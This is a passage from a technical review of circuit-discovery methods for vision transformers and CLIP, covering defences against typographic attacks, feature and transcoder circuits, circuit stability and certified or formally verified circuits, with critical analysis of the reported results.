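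$$h_p^{\text{steered}} = h_p - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_{j,p}, \qquad c_p = \frac{\langle h_p, v_{j,p}\rangle}{\|v_{j,p}\|^2}.$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The coefficient $c_p$ measures how far the output points along the text direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, so $c = 3$. With $\alpha = 1$, steering gives $(0, 4)$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it gives $(1.5, 4)$. An output of $(-3, 4)$ points away from the text direction, so the ReLU gives zero and steering leaves the output unchanged.

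The table gives averages over the attack words, before and after steering. Attack success is the share of images where the model's top answer is the added word.

| Text style | Attack success | Accuracy on images without text | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
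| Border text | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the size of that drop is partly their choice. Their finding is the resulting loss of accuracy on images without text, which is only 1.2 percentage points for large text and 1.4 for small text, but 7.2 for border text. They suggest that border text reduces accuracy more because it disturbs the image more.

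The table's success rates before steering are suspiciously similar across the three styles. In the study's separate measurements of the unsteered attacks, the same 12 words succeeded on average 39% of the time as large text, 61% as small text and 67% along the border. All three rows of the table may therefore come from tests on images with large text. If so, the border row measures how well a circuit found with border text defends against large text, and the defence remains untested against small and border text, the two stronger styles.

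### Separating the direction from the edges

Steering uses a set of directions and a set of edges, and either could explain its success. The directions come from comparing images with and without text, so subtracting them might weaken the attack almost anywhere in the network, even if the circuit were wrong.

Żukowska and colleagues showed that the choice of edges matters by steering the same number of random edges, and also random edges from outside the circuit. Steering random edges more strongly reduced accuracy about as much as it did with the circuit, but it reduced attack success by a smaller amount and less consistently. With edges from outside the circuit, attack success barely fell until accuracy had deteriorated badly. Strong steering up to the middle layers made the attack more successful than without steering.

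It is less clear whether the test acts on individual edges. The formula changes a component's output, but an edge connects that component to only one receiver. If every receiver gets the changed output, the intervention acts on components, not edges. In the 2,041-edge graph, a random tenth of the edges would include at least one from about two-thirds of the attention heads, so the random control would steer many of the same heads as the circuit. The random edges worked much less well, so either the steering does act on single edges or the attack circuits are much smaller than a tenth of the graph.

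The controls vary which edges are steered but not the directions. Random directions would be a weak control, because removing one from a 768-dimensional space would change almost nothing. Steering the "orange" circuit with the directions for "church" would be more informative. If this also stopped the word "orange" from causing misclassification, the directions would mostly represent the presence of text; otherwise, they would represent something specific to each word. Steering every edge in the network would also be a useful comparison. If that worked equally well with the same side effects, finding the circuit would have added nothing to the defence.

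Steering could also stop the attack by making the model worse at recognising oranges. The "orange" directions may include the concept of an orange as well as the written word, in which case steering would remove both. ImageNet accuracy would barely show this, because oranges are one of 1,000 equally common categories, so misclassifying every orange would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Checking for it would require testing the steered model on photographs of oranges.

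Successful steering with these controls shows that the attack depends on activations along the chosen edges. Vi-CD selected these edges because patching them changed the output, so steering confirms the result with a different intervention. Steering doesn't show that the circuit contains every path through which the word can affect the output, or that every edge in the circuit is necessary.

### Danger words in captions

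Żukowska and colleagues also tested steering on RoCOCO, a benchmark in which a model must find the right caption for a photograph. Some captions contain inserted words related to danger, such as the names of weapons. The error measure is how often an altered caption ranks among the top results for a harmless photograph.

They steered the image encoder along its class circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The error fell from 11.68% to 5.15%, 5.69% and 4.86% respectively. With random edges, it fell to 9.09%, 9.23% and 8.79%. Random edges gave about 40% of the reduction, so the other 60% depended on choosing the circuit's edges.

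The share of photographs for which the correct caption ranked first rose from 40.4% to between 42.0% and 43.5%. Some increase is expected, because when an altered caption no longer ranks first, the correct one may rank first instead.

RoCOCO alters words in the captions, not in the images, so it doesn't test typographic attacks. It mostly shows that steering can make image vectors less similar to captions about weapons. Subtracting a weapon direction from the final image vector might do the same without any circuit. The benchmark doesn't show whether the steered model can still find the right caption for a photograph of a rifle.

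### Dyslexify: removing attention heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched for attention heads instead of edges. They first trained linear classifiers to identify the object and the added word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object accumulated gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers generally increased the information the classifiers could find, while MLP blocks reduced it. Hufe and colleagues therefore searched only for heads that carry information about text to the class token.

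In Vi-CD, steering only the edges that enter early layers was enough to weaken the attack. This and the previous finding can both be right if early layers process the letters at their patch positions and later heads move the result to the class token.

Dyslexify scores each head by how much of the class token's attention to the patches falls on text:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text patches}} A_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{all patches}} A_t},$$

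where $A_t$ is the class token's attention to patch $t$. Hufe and colleagues added up this score over 10,000 photographs with text in the bottom two rows of patches. In a model with 14 rows, a head that paid equal attention to every patch would score 2/14, or 0.14, on each photograph.

They then went through the heads from highest score to lowest, adding a head to the circuit only if removing it improved accuracy on attacked images. The search stopped when accuracy on images without text would have fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten unhelpful heads in a row. Removing a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero while leaving its contributions to the patch positions unchanged.

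The next table shows accuracy on attacked images from 100 ImageNet categories. The last column is for a simple alternative, which blurs the text that a text detector finds in the image.

| Model | Heads removed | Original model | Dyslexify | Blurring the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
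| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Removing the circuits changed accuracy on images without text by less than 0.7 points in every model. It also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three datasets of real objects with handwritten notes. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, added text reduced accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing a circuit found for that model raised it to 81.4%.

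Blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models, though it has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once. Blurring requires no knowledge of the network, so a successful defence by itself is weak evidence that the circuit is correct.

Removing the heads lowered accuracy on a test of reading single words by 8 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of words to choose from. In ViT-B, accuracy with the shorter word lists fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The heads therefore matter much more for reading than for recognising objects, although the models can still read to some extent without them.

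Hufe and colleagues also changed the heads' attention without removing them. In these heads, the class token can attend to itself, which limits how much information it takes from the image patches. Increasing the class token's attention to itself weakened the attack, and decreasing it had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than removal alone, because if the increase had only caused general damage to the network, a decrease would be unlikely to make the written word more influential.

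### Comparing the heads with random ones

Dyslexify has no comparison with random heads, but later work on a similar defence does. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) select heads from the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP models and make the class token attend only to itself in these heads. For each model, they also try 20 random sets of heads, with the same number of heads from the same layers.

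Their chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points, depending on the model, while the average effect of the random sets ranged from a 5.1-point loss to a 7.9-point gain. On images without text, the random sets lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, compared with at most 3.3 for the chosen heads.

However, the effects of individual random sets varied widely. In ViT-bigG/14, the largest model, they ranged from a loss of 45.6 points to a gain of 12.6, almost the same as the 12.8-point gain from the chosen heads. Testing only one random set could therefore make the chosen heads look far better than random ones or barely better.

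Liu and colleagues also tested what one of their selection scores detects. The score ranks heads by how strongly their activity depends on text added along the image's border. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking as real words (rank correlation 0.98), so the heads seem to respond to letter shapes rather than readable words. A blank border predicted which heads mattered in that model almost as well as text did, so some of the heads may be attending to borders. Dyslexify's score could have the same problem, since its text is always at the bottom of the image, but its later step keeps only heads whose removal helps.

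Different sets of heads can also give similar protection. The same group's *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) again searched only the last fifth of the layers. In ViT-B/16, suppressing the heads it found raised accuracy on one of the datasets with handwritten notes to 68.7%, compared with 68.3% for Dyslexify. But the head with Dyslexify's highest score in ViT-B is in layer 6, about halfway through the network and outside the layers searched. In ViT-H/14, suppressing 15 heads raised accuracy on the same dataset from 53.4% to 76.3%, more than Dyslexify achieved by removing 24.

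One would expect this if the word is processed in several stages. Blocking any one stage would stop the attack, so a successful intervention can identify one stage that the attack depends on and miss the rest of the pathway, as the deletion test can with an AND gate.

Protecting the class token may not be enough for vision-language models, which usually pass the patch positions to a language model as well. When Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' entire outputs to zero in such models, the improvements were small. Zeroing a random set of heads from the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions. The selected heads had an advantage only on the hardest questions, where zeroing them gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than zeroing the random set.

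## Circuits built from learned features in vision transformers

A graph of attention heads and MLP blocks is small enough to search edge by edge, but its circuits are hard to interpret. Each edge carries a 768-dimensional vector at every token position, and the same head may pass on information about stripes in one photograph and fence posts in another. Neurons are smaller units, but many also respond to several unrelated things.

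Sparse autoencoders supply nodes that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers call each vector in the set a feature and hope it stands for one recognisable thing, such as fur or the colour green.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built circuits from such features in three models. One was a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels, one was a CLIP model of the same shape, and the third was DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Their autoencoders turn an activation vector $x$ into feature activations $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

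$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ then adds up the vectors of the features TopK kept, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constant $b$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. The difference, $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$, is the reconstruction error.

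### What the features respond to

Kim and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. They described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 across the three models. They and 16 people from outside the field then rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer. The middle layers, which included features for things like the gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

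Early features mostly describe single patches. One in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but it fails when the edge of a patch cuts through the corner. Later features depend less on such details. For example, one responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

Some early features detect curves, as channels in InceptionV1 do. When Kim and colleagues drew curves at different angles, each of these features responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. Other features respond to a position in the image, regardless of what appears there. In early layers these pick out single rows, columns or patches, and in later layers they cover broader, blurrier areas.

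### From features to a circuit

The residual replacement model replaces the residual stream at each layer with features. Its nodes are these features plus one error node per layer, and its edges join only neighbouring layers. Longer edges are unnecessary because the residual stream after one layer contains everything that later layers receive. However, each edge combines the effects of the attention heads, the MLP block and the direct copy between two layers, so the graph can show that a "line" feature contributes to a "curve" feature, but not through which head or block.

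The score of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the target category's logit minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has activation 4 and median 0. If each unit of it raises an "apple" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the target by 2, the edge scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4$. This is attribution patching with the median as the corrupted value.

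With $T$ token positions, each pair of features has $T^2$ such scores, one for every pair of positions. Kim and colleagues need only their total, so they add up the receiving side before taking the gradient:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{T} g_j\, d_j\Big](u_i - u'_i), \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j},$$

with $g_j$ held fixed. One backward pass per receiving feature then replaces $T$ passes, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster and brings it down to a few seconds per image. As in Vi-CD, the circuit doesn't show where in the image an effect occurs.

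The search works backwards from the output.

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features with the largest effect on the target.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edge scores to the features already selected, and keep the $k$ with the highest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Cross-layer attribution, the method for channels, selects nodes in a similar way, but its scores don't take the output into account. Here every edge score includes the gradient of the target, so a feature scores low if it strongly influences the next layer but doesn't affect the output.

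Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so Kim and colleagues also adapted LibraGrad, an existing method. It changes the backward pass through operations such as attention and normalisation so that the contributions of the parts add up to the output. This affects only the ranking of the features, because the tests of the finished circuits run the model forwards.

### Apples, curves and the left side of things

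Each circuit that Kim and colleagues draw explains one image and has three features per layer. In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers mostly detect green. Features for round shapes appear next, then one for round fruit, and finally one that responds only to Granny Smiths.

Many edges in this circuit seem to just copy a feature from one layer to the next. The strongest edges usually join the two features whose vectors are most alike, such as "green" in one layer and "green" in the next. A circuit with 33 nodes may therefore contain far fewer than 33 steps of computation.

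The same search can explain a feature when that feature's activation replaces the category's logit as the target. For a feature that detects the upper half of a curve, the search found colour-contrast features that feed a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector, which feeds the target. Researchers had traced a similar sequence by hand in InceptionV1. The circuit for a feature that responds to the left side of objects starts with narrow position features, which combine into a broader one.

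### Faithfulness as an area under a curve

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, setting removed features to their median values. They calculated normalised faithfulness at 11 circuit sizes, from none of the features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve.

| Nodes and search method | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
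| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, cross-layer attribution | 56.3% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| Features, full method without LibraGrad | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The full method is clearly the best of these, and correcting the gradients accounts for 20 to 30 points of its score. Cross-layer attribution does much worse, although Kim and colleagues had to reimplement it because the original code wasn't public.

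It is hard to tell from these areas how faithful a small circuit is. Random neurons score almost exactly 25%, which is the area on an ordinary linear scale if faithfulness stays at zero until a circuit has half of the neurons and then rises in a straight line to 1. On such a scale, circuits with more than a tenth of the features take up 90% of the axis. If faithfulness never falls as a circuit grows, the ViT's 94.1% implies a faithfulness of at least 0.6 with 10% of the features, but CLIP's 82.3% would be possible even if its circuits had zero faithfulness at that size.

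The circuits in the diagrams are much smaller. Judging by how its features are numbered, the ViT has about 3,000 in its largest layer, so three features are about 0.1% of them. Replacing a useless circuit of this size with a perfect one would change the area by only 0.1 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also cap faithfulness at 1, so a circuit that doubles the model's score counts as perfect.

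A circuit with 10% of the features may not be small, because most features are inactive on any one image. The same is true of language models. When Li and Subramani compared clean and corrupted inputs in Gemma-2-2B, only 10,700 to 31,100 of its 425,984 features (2.5% to 7.3%) differed between the two, so a circuit with 10% of the features could include every one that matters.

Removing the circuits eliminated more than 99% of the target score in all three models, again measured as an area over all circuit sizes. Removing random features eliminated 78% to 90% of it, so this test hardly distinguishes good circuits from bad ones.

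For a third measure, Kim and colleagues tested the links inside the circuit by removing the selected features in one layer and recording how far the selected features in later layers fell. The average drop was 54–55%, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. This is good evidence that the selected features influence one another, but removing a layer's whole selection at once doesn't test individual edges.

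### Removing graffiti from freight cars

Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat it as evidence of a freight car. Kim and colleagues chose seven categories with known shortcuts of this kind. For each, they drew the circuit for one image that contained the shortcut, identified the responsible feature by eye and removed it from the ViT. In the freight car circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels feed the final "freight car" feature.

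They then measured how often an image of the real object scored higher than an image with only the shortcut. Removing one feature per category, found from a single image, raised this rate from 85.4% to 90.4% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses each category's whole training set, reached 91.7%, so removing one feature per category gave about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

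This result is useful, but the drop in accuracy may be more harmful than it looks. If it all came from the seven affected categories, their accuracy fell by an average of 14 points. The experiment also doesn't depend on the edges. Ranking the features in one layer by their effect on the "freight car" score might have revealed the graffiti feature without any circuit.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

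A circuit of features can be faithful to the feature-only model, in which the autoencoders' reconstructions $\hat x$ replace the activations $x$ at every layer, without being faithful to the original model. Suppose a photograph of a zebra scores 8 in the original model, 6 in the feature-only model, and 0 with everything removed. A circuit that scores 6 matches the feature-only model's score, but its faithfulness to the original is 6/8 = 0.75.

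Kim and colleagues deal with this by making the error a node. Since $x = \hat x + \varepsilon$, the full graph computes exactly what the original model does, and the faithfulness scores compare each circuit with the original. However, the search can also select error nodes, and nobody knows what they represent. One appears in the circuit for the left side of objects. In the Granny Smith circuit, the error seems to matter between layers 8 and 9, where the feature specific to Granny Smiths first appears, so the most interesting step in that circuit is only partly explained.

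They also limit the size of the error by using only autoencoders with

$$\frac{\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\|x\|^2} < 0.15.$$

This limit is looser than it sounds. The square root of 0.15 is 0.39, so the error vector can be 39% as long as the activation. Limiting the error's length also doesn't limit its effect, because a short error in a direction that later layers rely on can affect the output more than a long one elsewhere. The most direct check would be to measure the models' accuracy without any error nodes, which Kim and colleagues don't do.

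Evidence from language models suggests that the error contains real information. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced a language model's MLP blocks with learned features, without corrections, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Adding the errors back makes the match exact, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the input the errors came from.

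### Transcoder circuits in CLIP

Two studies from 2026 measured this loss in vision transformers. Both used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Both left the attention heads unchanged.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) used transcoders that predict each block's MLP output from features of earlier layers as well as its own. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the transcoders explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs, but replacing all 12 blocks reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories from 80.4% to 68.9%. Accuracy didn't fall when the blocks were replaced only at the class token or only in the last five layers. Small errors at the patch positions evidently build up from the early layers on. Accuracy fell less in ViT-B/16, from 84.3% to 80.9%.

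Ding and colleagues, who studied how OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 recognises icons for abstract concepts such as "angry", found a smaller loss of accuracy. Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the altered model gave the same answer as the original on just 90.2% of the images, so more answers changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. Their transcoders also allow 1,024 active features per token, compared with 128 for Chatzoudis and colleagues, so describing an MLP output can take more numbers than the 768 it contains.

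Ding and colleagues' circuits contained an average of only 162 of 589,824 features per image, or 0.03%. On their own, these circuits recovered hardly any of the target's logit and did no better than random circuits of the same size.

Nearly restoring the logit requires adding the most active 4% of the features outside the circuit. If that means 4% of all outside features, active or not, it is about 23,600 features, or 146 times as many as the circuit contains. Only about 5% of all features are active on a typical image, so this would be roughly four-fifths of the active ones. The circuit still appears to be necessary, because when a random circuit replaced it, restoring all the other features didn't bring the logit back.

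Learned features may not always be the best nodes either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested language models with 10 to 100 active units per token. TopK transcoders, the type Ding and colleagues use, scored no better than ordinary MLP neurons at replacing the original computation. The neurons that Kim and colleagues compared with their features appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so a circuit of MLP neurons would be a harder baseline.

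## Whether a repeated search returns the same circuit

If another sample of photographs produces a different circuit for the same class, it is hard to call either circuit the model's way of recognising that class. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per Imagenette class, each time on a new sample of 128 photographs, and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with this similarity share 150 to 178 edges, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about 20.

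Żukowska and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs, and the average similarity between the circuits rose with each increase.

Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both ViT-B and OpenCLIP. Most of them were classed as "unstable", meaning that they appeared in fewer than half of the runs. One possible reason is that a layer has 12 heads but only one MLP block, so each head probably contributes less, which would put more of its edges close to the pruning threshold. The category may also be misleading, because an edge that no run selects appears in 0% of runs and would count as unstable even though all 20 runs gave the same result for it. The graph has 1,728 edges from heads to later attention inputs and MLP blocks, so a circuit of 200 edges has to leave out most of them. Żukowska and colleagues don't say whether they excluded edges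 that no run selected from the count.

### How large the stable core is

Żukowska and colleagues report that "34.5% of all edges" appear in 90–100% of the runs for a class. They don't say what "all edges" means or which model the percentage is for.

If the figure is a share of all 2,041 edges in the graph, the stable core has 704 edges. Each appears in at least 90% of runs, so the average circuit must contain at least 634 edges, or 31% of the graph. The ViT-B circuits contain fewer than 10% of the edges, so the figure can't be a share of the whole graph for ViT-B. It could be for OpenCLIP, since the text gives no exact size for those circuits, but it describes them as extremely sparse.

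The figure makes more sense as a share of the edges that appear in at least one run. Suppose every circuit for a class has 200 edges, of which 160 appear in every run and 40 are drawn at random from a pool of 320. Over 20 runs, about 460 different edges appear, and the 160 constant ones make up 35% of them. Two such circuits share about 165 edges, which gives a similarity of 0.70. Both the 35% and the 0.70 match the published numbers.

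A third possibility is that the figure is a share of the edges in a typical circuit. The core would then have only about 70 of 200 edges, and many of the others would have to appear in somewhat less than 90% of runs. It isn't clear from the text which reading is correct, so the core could be most of a circuit or only a third of it.

Each class has a different core, and the cores of similar classes overlap more, as their full circuits do. Żukowska and colleagues also say that the core persists under distribution shift, but they drew all the samples for a class from the same distribution, so their experiment didn't test this.

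### Redundancy in the model or noise in the search

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the imperfect overlap as redundancy in the model. On this view, several overlapping subgraphs can perform the same function, just as either input of an OR gate can turn on its output, and each run finds one of them. In their appendix, they also attribute the imperfect overlap to randomness in the search, where small differences in which edges are kept can build up.

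Sampling noise could produce the same result without any redundancy. Vi-CD's threshold for zebras in ViT-B is 0.0551. Suppose that deleting an edge changes the output by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between photographs. The edge should stay in the circuit, but the average over 128 photographs has a standard error of 0.009, so it would fall below the threshold in about 29% of runs, or about 44% with 8 photographs. If many edges are this close to the threshold, similarity should rise with sample size, as it does.

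Part of the variation in language-model circuits comes from errors in the gradient, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduces these errors with a better estimate. Vi-CD avoids them by patching every edge. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that scores vary from input to input even with exact patching. Any search that averages scores over a limited dataset and then makes a yes-or-no choice will therefore still have some variation.

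If Vi-CD runs its tests in a fixed order, it keeps the same input of an OR gate every time unless something else differs between runs, such as the sample of photographs. A small difference can then switch the circuit to the other redundant route.

Running the stable core alone can help distinguish the explanations. If the varying edges are alternatives to one another, the core should fail alone but work with the extra edges from any one run. If they are borderline edges with small effects, the core should do nearly as well without them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on language models. A shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model, and the paper concludes that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. Interchangeability still needs testing each time, because *Explanation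 Multiplicity* (2026) found that language-model circuits from different analytic choices were functionally uncorrelated, though more stable than random ones.

Another test would keep the photographs fixed and change the order in which Vi-CD visits the edges. Any differences between the resulting circuits would have to come from the way edges depend on one another, not from sampling noise.

Patching in the opposite direction would identify OR gates more directly. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that putting clean values into a corrupted run reveals every input of an OR gate, because each can switch the gate on by itself. This method misses the inputs of AND gates, which the usual direction finds. If the edges that vary between Vi-CD runs belong to OR gates, a search in this direction should return all of them in nearly every run.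 Borderline edges would probably still appear in some runs and not others.

### Voting over random subsets of the images

Anani and colleagues make a search more repeatable by keeping only the components it selects consistently. Their method works with any search that turns a set of images into a circuit. For image models, they apply the method to each class.

1. Start with 50 images and delete each one with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
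2. Run the search on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Keep a component if its true inclusion probability is above 0.95, with enough statistical confidence. Exclude it if the probability is below 0.05. In between, the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

The vote gives a guarantee because an image can't influence a run that deletes it. If one of the 50 images is replaced, each run has a 0.6 probability of deleting the image in that position, which leaves its result unchanged. At worst, the replacement reverses the result of all the remaining runs. The inclusion probability can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, and the component still wins a majority. The same reasoning covers adding or removing an image.

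With $r$ such edits, a run deletes all the affected images with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, so the inclusion probability can fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. If it starts above the threshold $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^r \geq 1.5 - \tau$. The largest number of edits the guarantee allows is therefore

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

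where the brackets mean rounding down. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, this gives one edit. With two edits, the probability could fall to 0.31.

Deleting more images allows more edits but leaves fewer images for each search. A deletion probability of 0.99 covers 59 edits, but it is useless with 50 images because most runs would have one or none left. With 1,000 images per class, about ten remain, and Anani and colleagues found that the certified circuits still outperformed the ordinary ones.

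The paper's theorem is stronger than its proof supports. It states that a component the method certifies will keep the same status after the edits, and Anani and colleagues conclude that the whole circuit stays unchanged. But the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. Suppose a search always selects a certain channel unless one unusual image is present. Without that image, the inclusion probability is 1, so the method certifies the channel. Adding the image lowers the probability to 0.6. The channel still has a majority, but the probability is below 0.95, so the method abstains and the channel leaves the certified circuit. A component just below 0.95 could also enter after an edit. The guarantee therefore holds for a certified component's place in a circuit chosen by majority vote, not for the certified circuit as a whole.

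### What the certified circuits do

Anani and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. The components were 3,840 channels at the ends of the four main stages in ResNet-101, and 9,216 output channels of the MLP blocks in ViT-B/16. The circuits in these vision models consist of nodes, but for GPT-2 small they certified edges. On three tasks, they matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy with 1.0–12.9% of the 32,491 edges, while EAP-IG used 4–30%.

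The ResNet-101 circuits' 95% accuracy on ImageNet was measured on the same 50 images per class that were used in the search, so tests on other datasets are better evidence of generalisation. The table gives the accuracy of the best circuit size in each case, with the share of channels in brackets.

| Test images | Full network | Highest-scoring channels | Certified channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
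| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

Here too the circuits score higher than the full network, so they don't reproduce its behaviour. The ImageNet-O row is the most worrying, because its images show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. Any category is a wrong answer, and the "accuracy" of 98% means that the circuits almost always assign these objects to their own category. The full network makes the same mistake in 81% of cases, since the dataset contains images that mislead classifiers.

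How much certified circuits improve on ordinary ones also depends on the network and the search. With two other ways of scoring channels in ResNet-101, certification raised ImageNet accuracy by only one or two points. In ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on all five datasets.

Stability can conflict with faithfulness. In the circuit for digital watches, the channels the method kept respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those it dropped respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues regard as spurious cues. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches in some photographs, a faithful circuit should include the channels that respond to them. A channel that matters in only a few photographs will appear in the circuit in some runs and not others, and the vote then removes it.

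When Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds, the circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.973. This figure isn't comparable to Vi-CD's 0.6–0.8. Vi-CD's repetitions used new samples, while these 40 started from the same 50 images and differed only in which ones they randomly deleted. Each of the 40 was also already an average over 1,000 runs. In another experiment, Anani and colleagues searched again on the unusual datasets. Certified circuits overlapped more with the original ones than ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where both varied widely.

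Applying the vote to Vi-CD would take far longer than it did for channels. Channel scores are averages over images, so Anani and colleagues calculated each image's score once and reused it, and 1,000 searches took only 2.4 times as long as one. Vi-CD's later tests depend on its earlier deletions, so every subset needs a new search. Each random subset would contain about 51 of the 128 images. At 0.58 seconds per edge for 200 examples, a search would take about five minutes, and 1,000 searches would take about three and a half days per class. Even then, a guarantee that holds when one image changes wouldn't cover a completely new sample.

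### Guarantees over a range of inputs

A circuit can match the model on every image in the search and still fail on images that differ only slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to rule this out. A verifier proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs, instead of testing examples one by one.

Their input guarantee concerns a few given images $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and every image $z$ whose pixel values differ from one of them by at most $\epsilon$. For all of these, the circuit $C$ must give the correct class nearly the same score as the full network $G$:

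$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \leq \delta.$$

Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and a circuit keeps only the first term. At $x = 0.9$ the omitted term is zero, so the circuit matches the network exactly. If $x$ can vary by 0.3, it can reach 1.2, where the omitted term is 0.2. With a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$, the circuit passes a test at 0.9 but fails verification over the whole range.

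To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier then calculates limits on the difference between their outputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether the difference stays within the tolerance, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for example one with a ReLU on and another with it off. The search is greedy, like ACDC's. It goes through the components from the last layers to the first and removes one only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

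They compared this with the same greedy search using only the given images. In the table, "holds" is the share of these ordinary circuits that also met the condition for every nearby image. All the verified circuits met it by design.

| Data | Components | Ordinary circuit | Holds | Verified circuit | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
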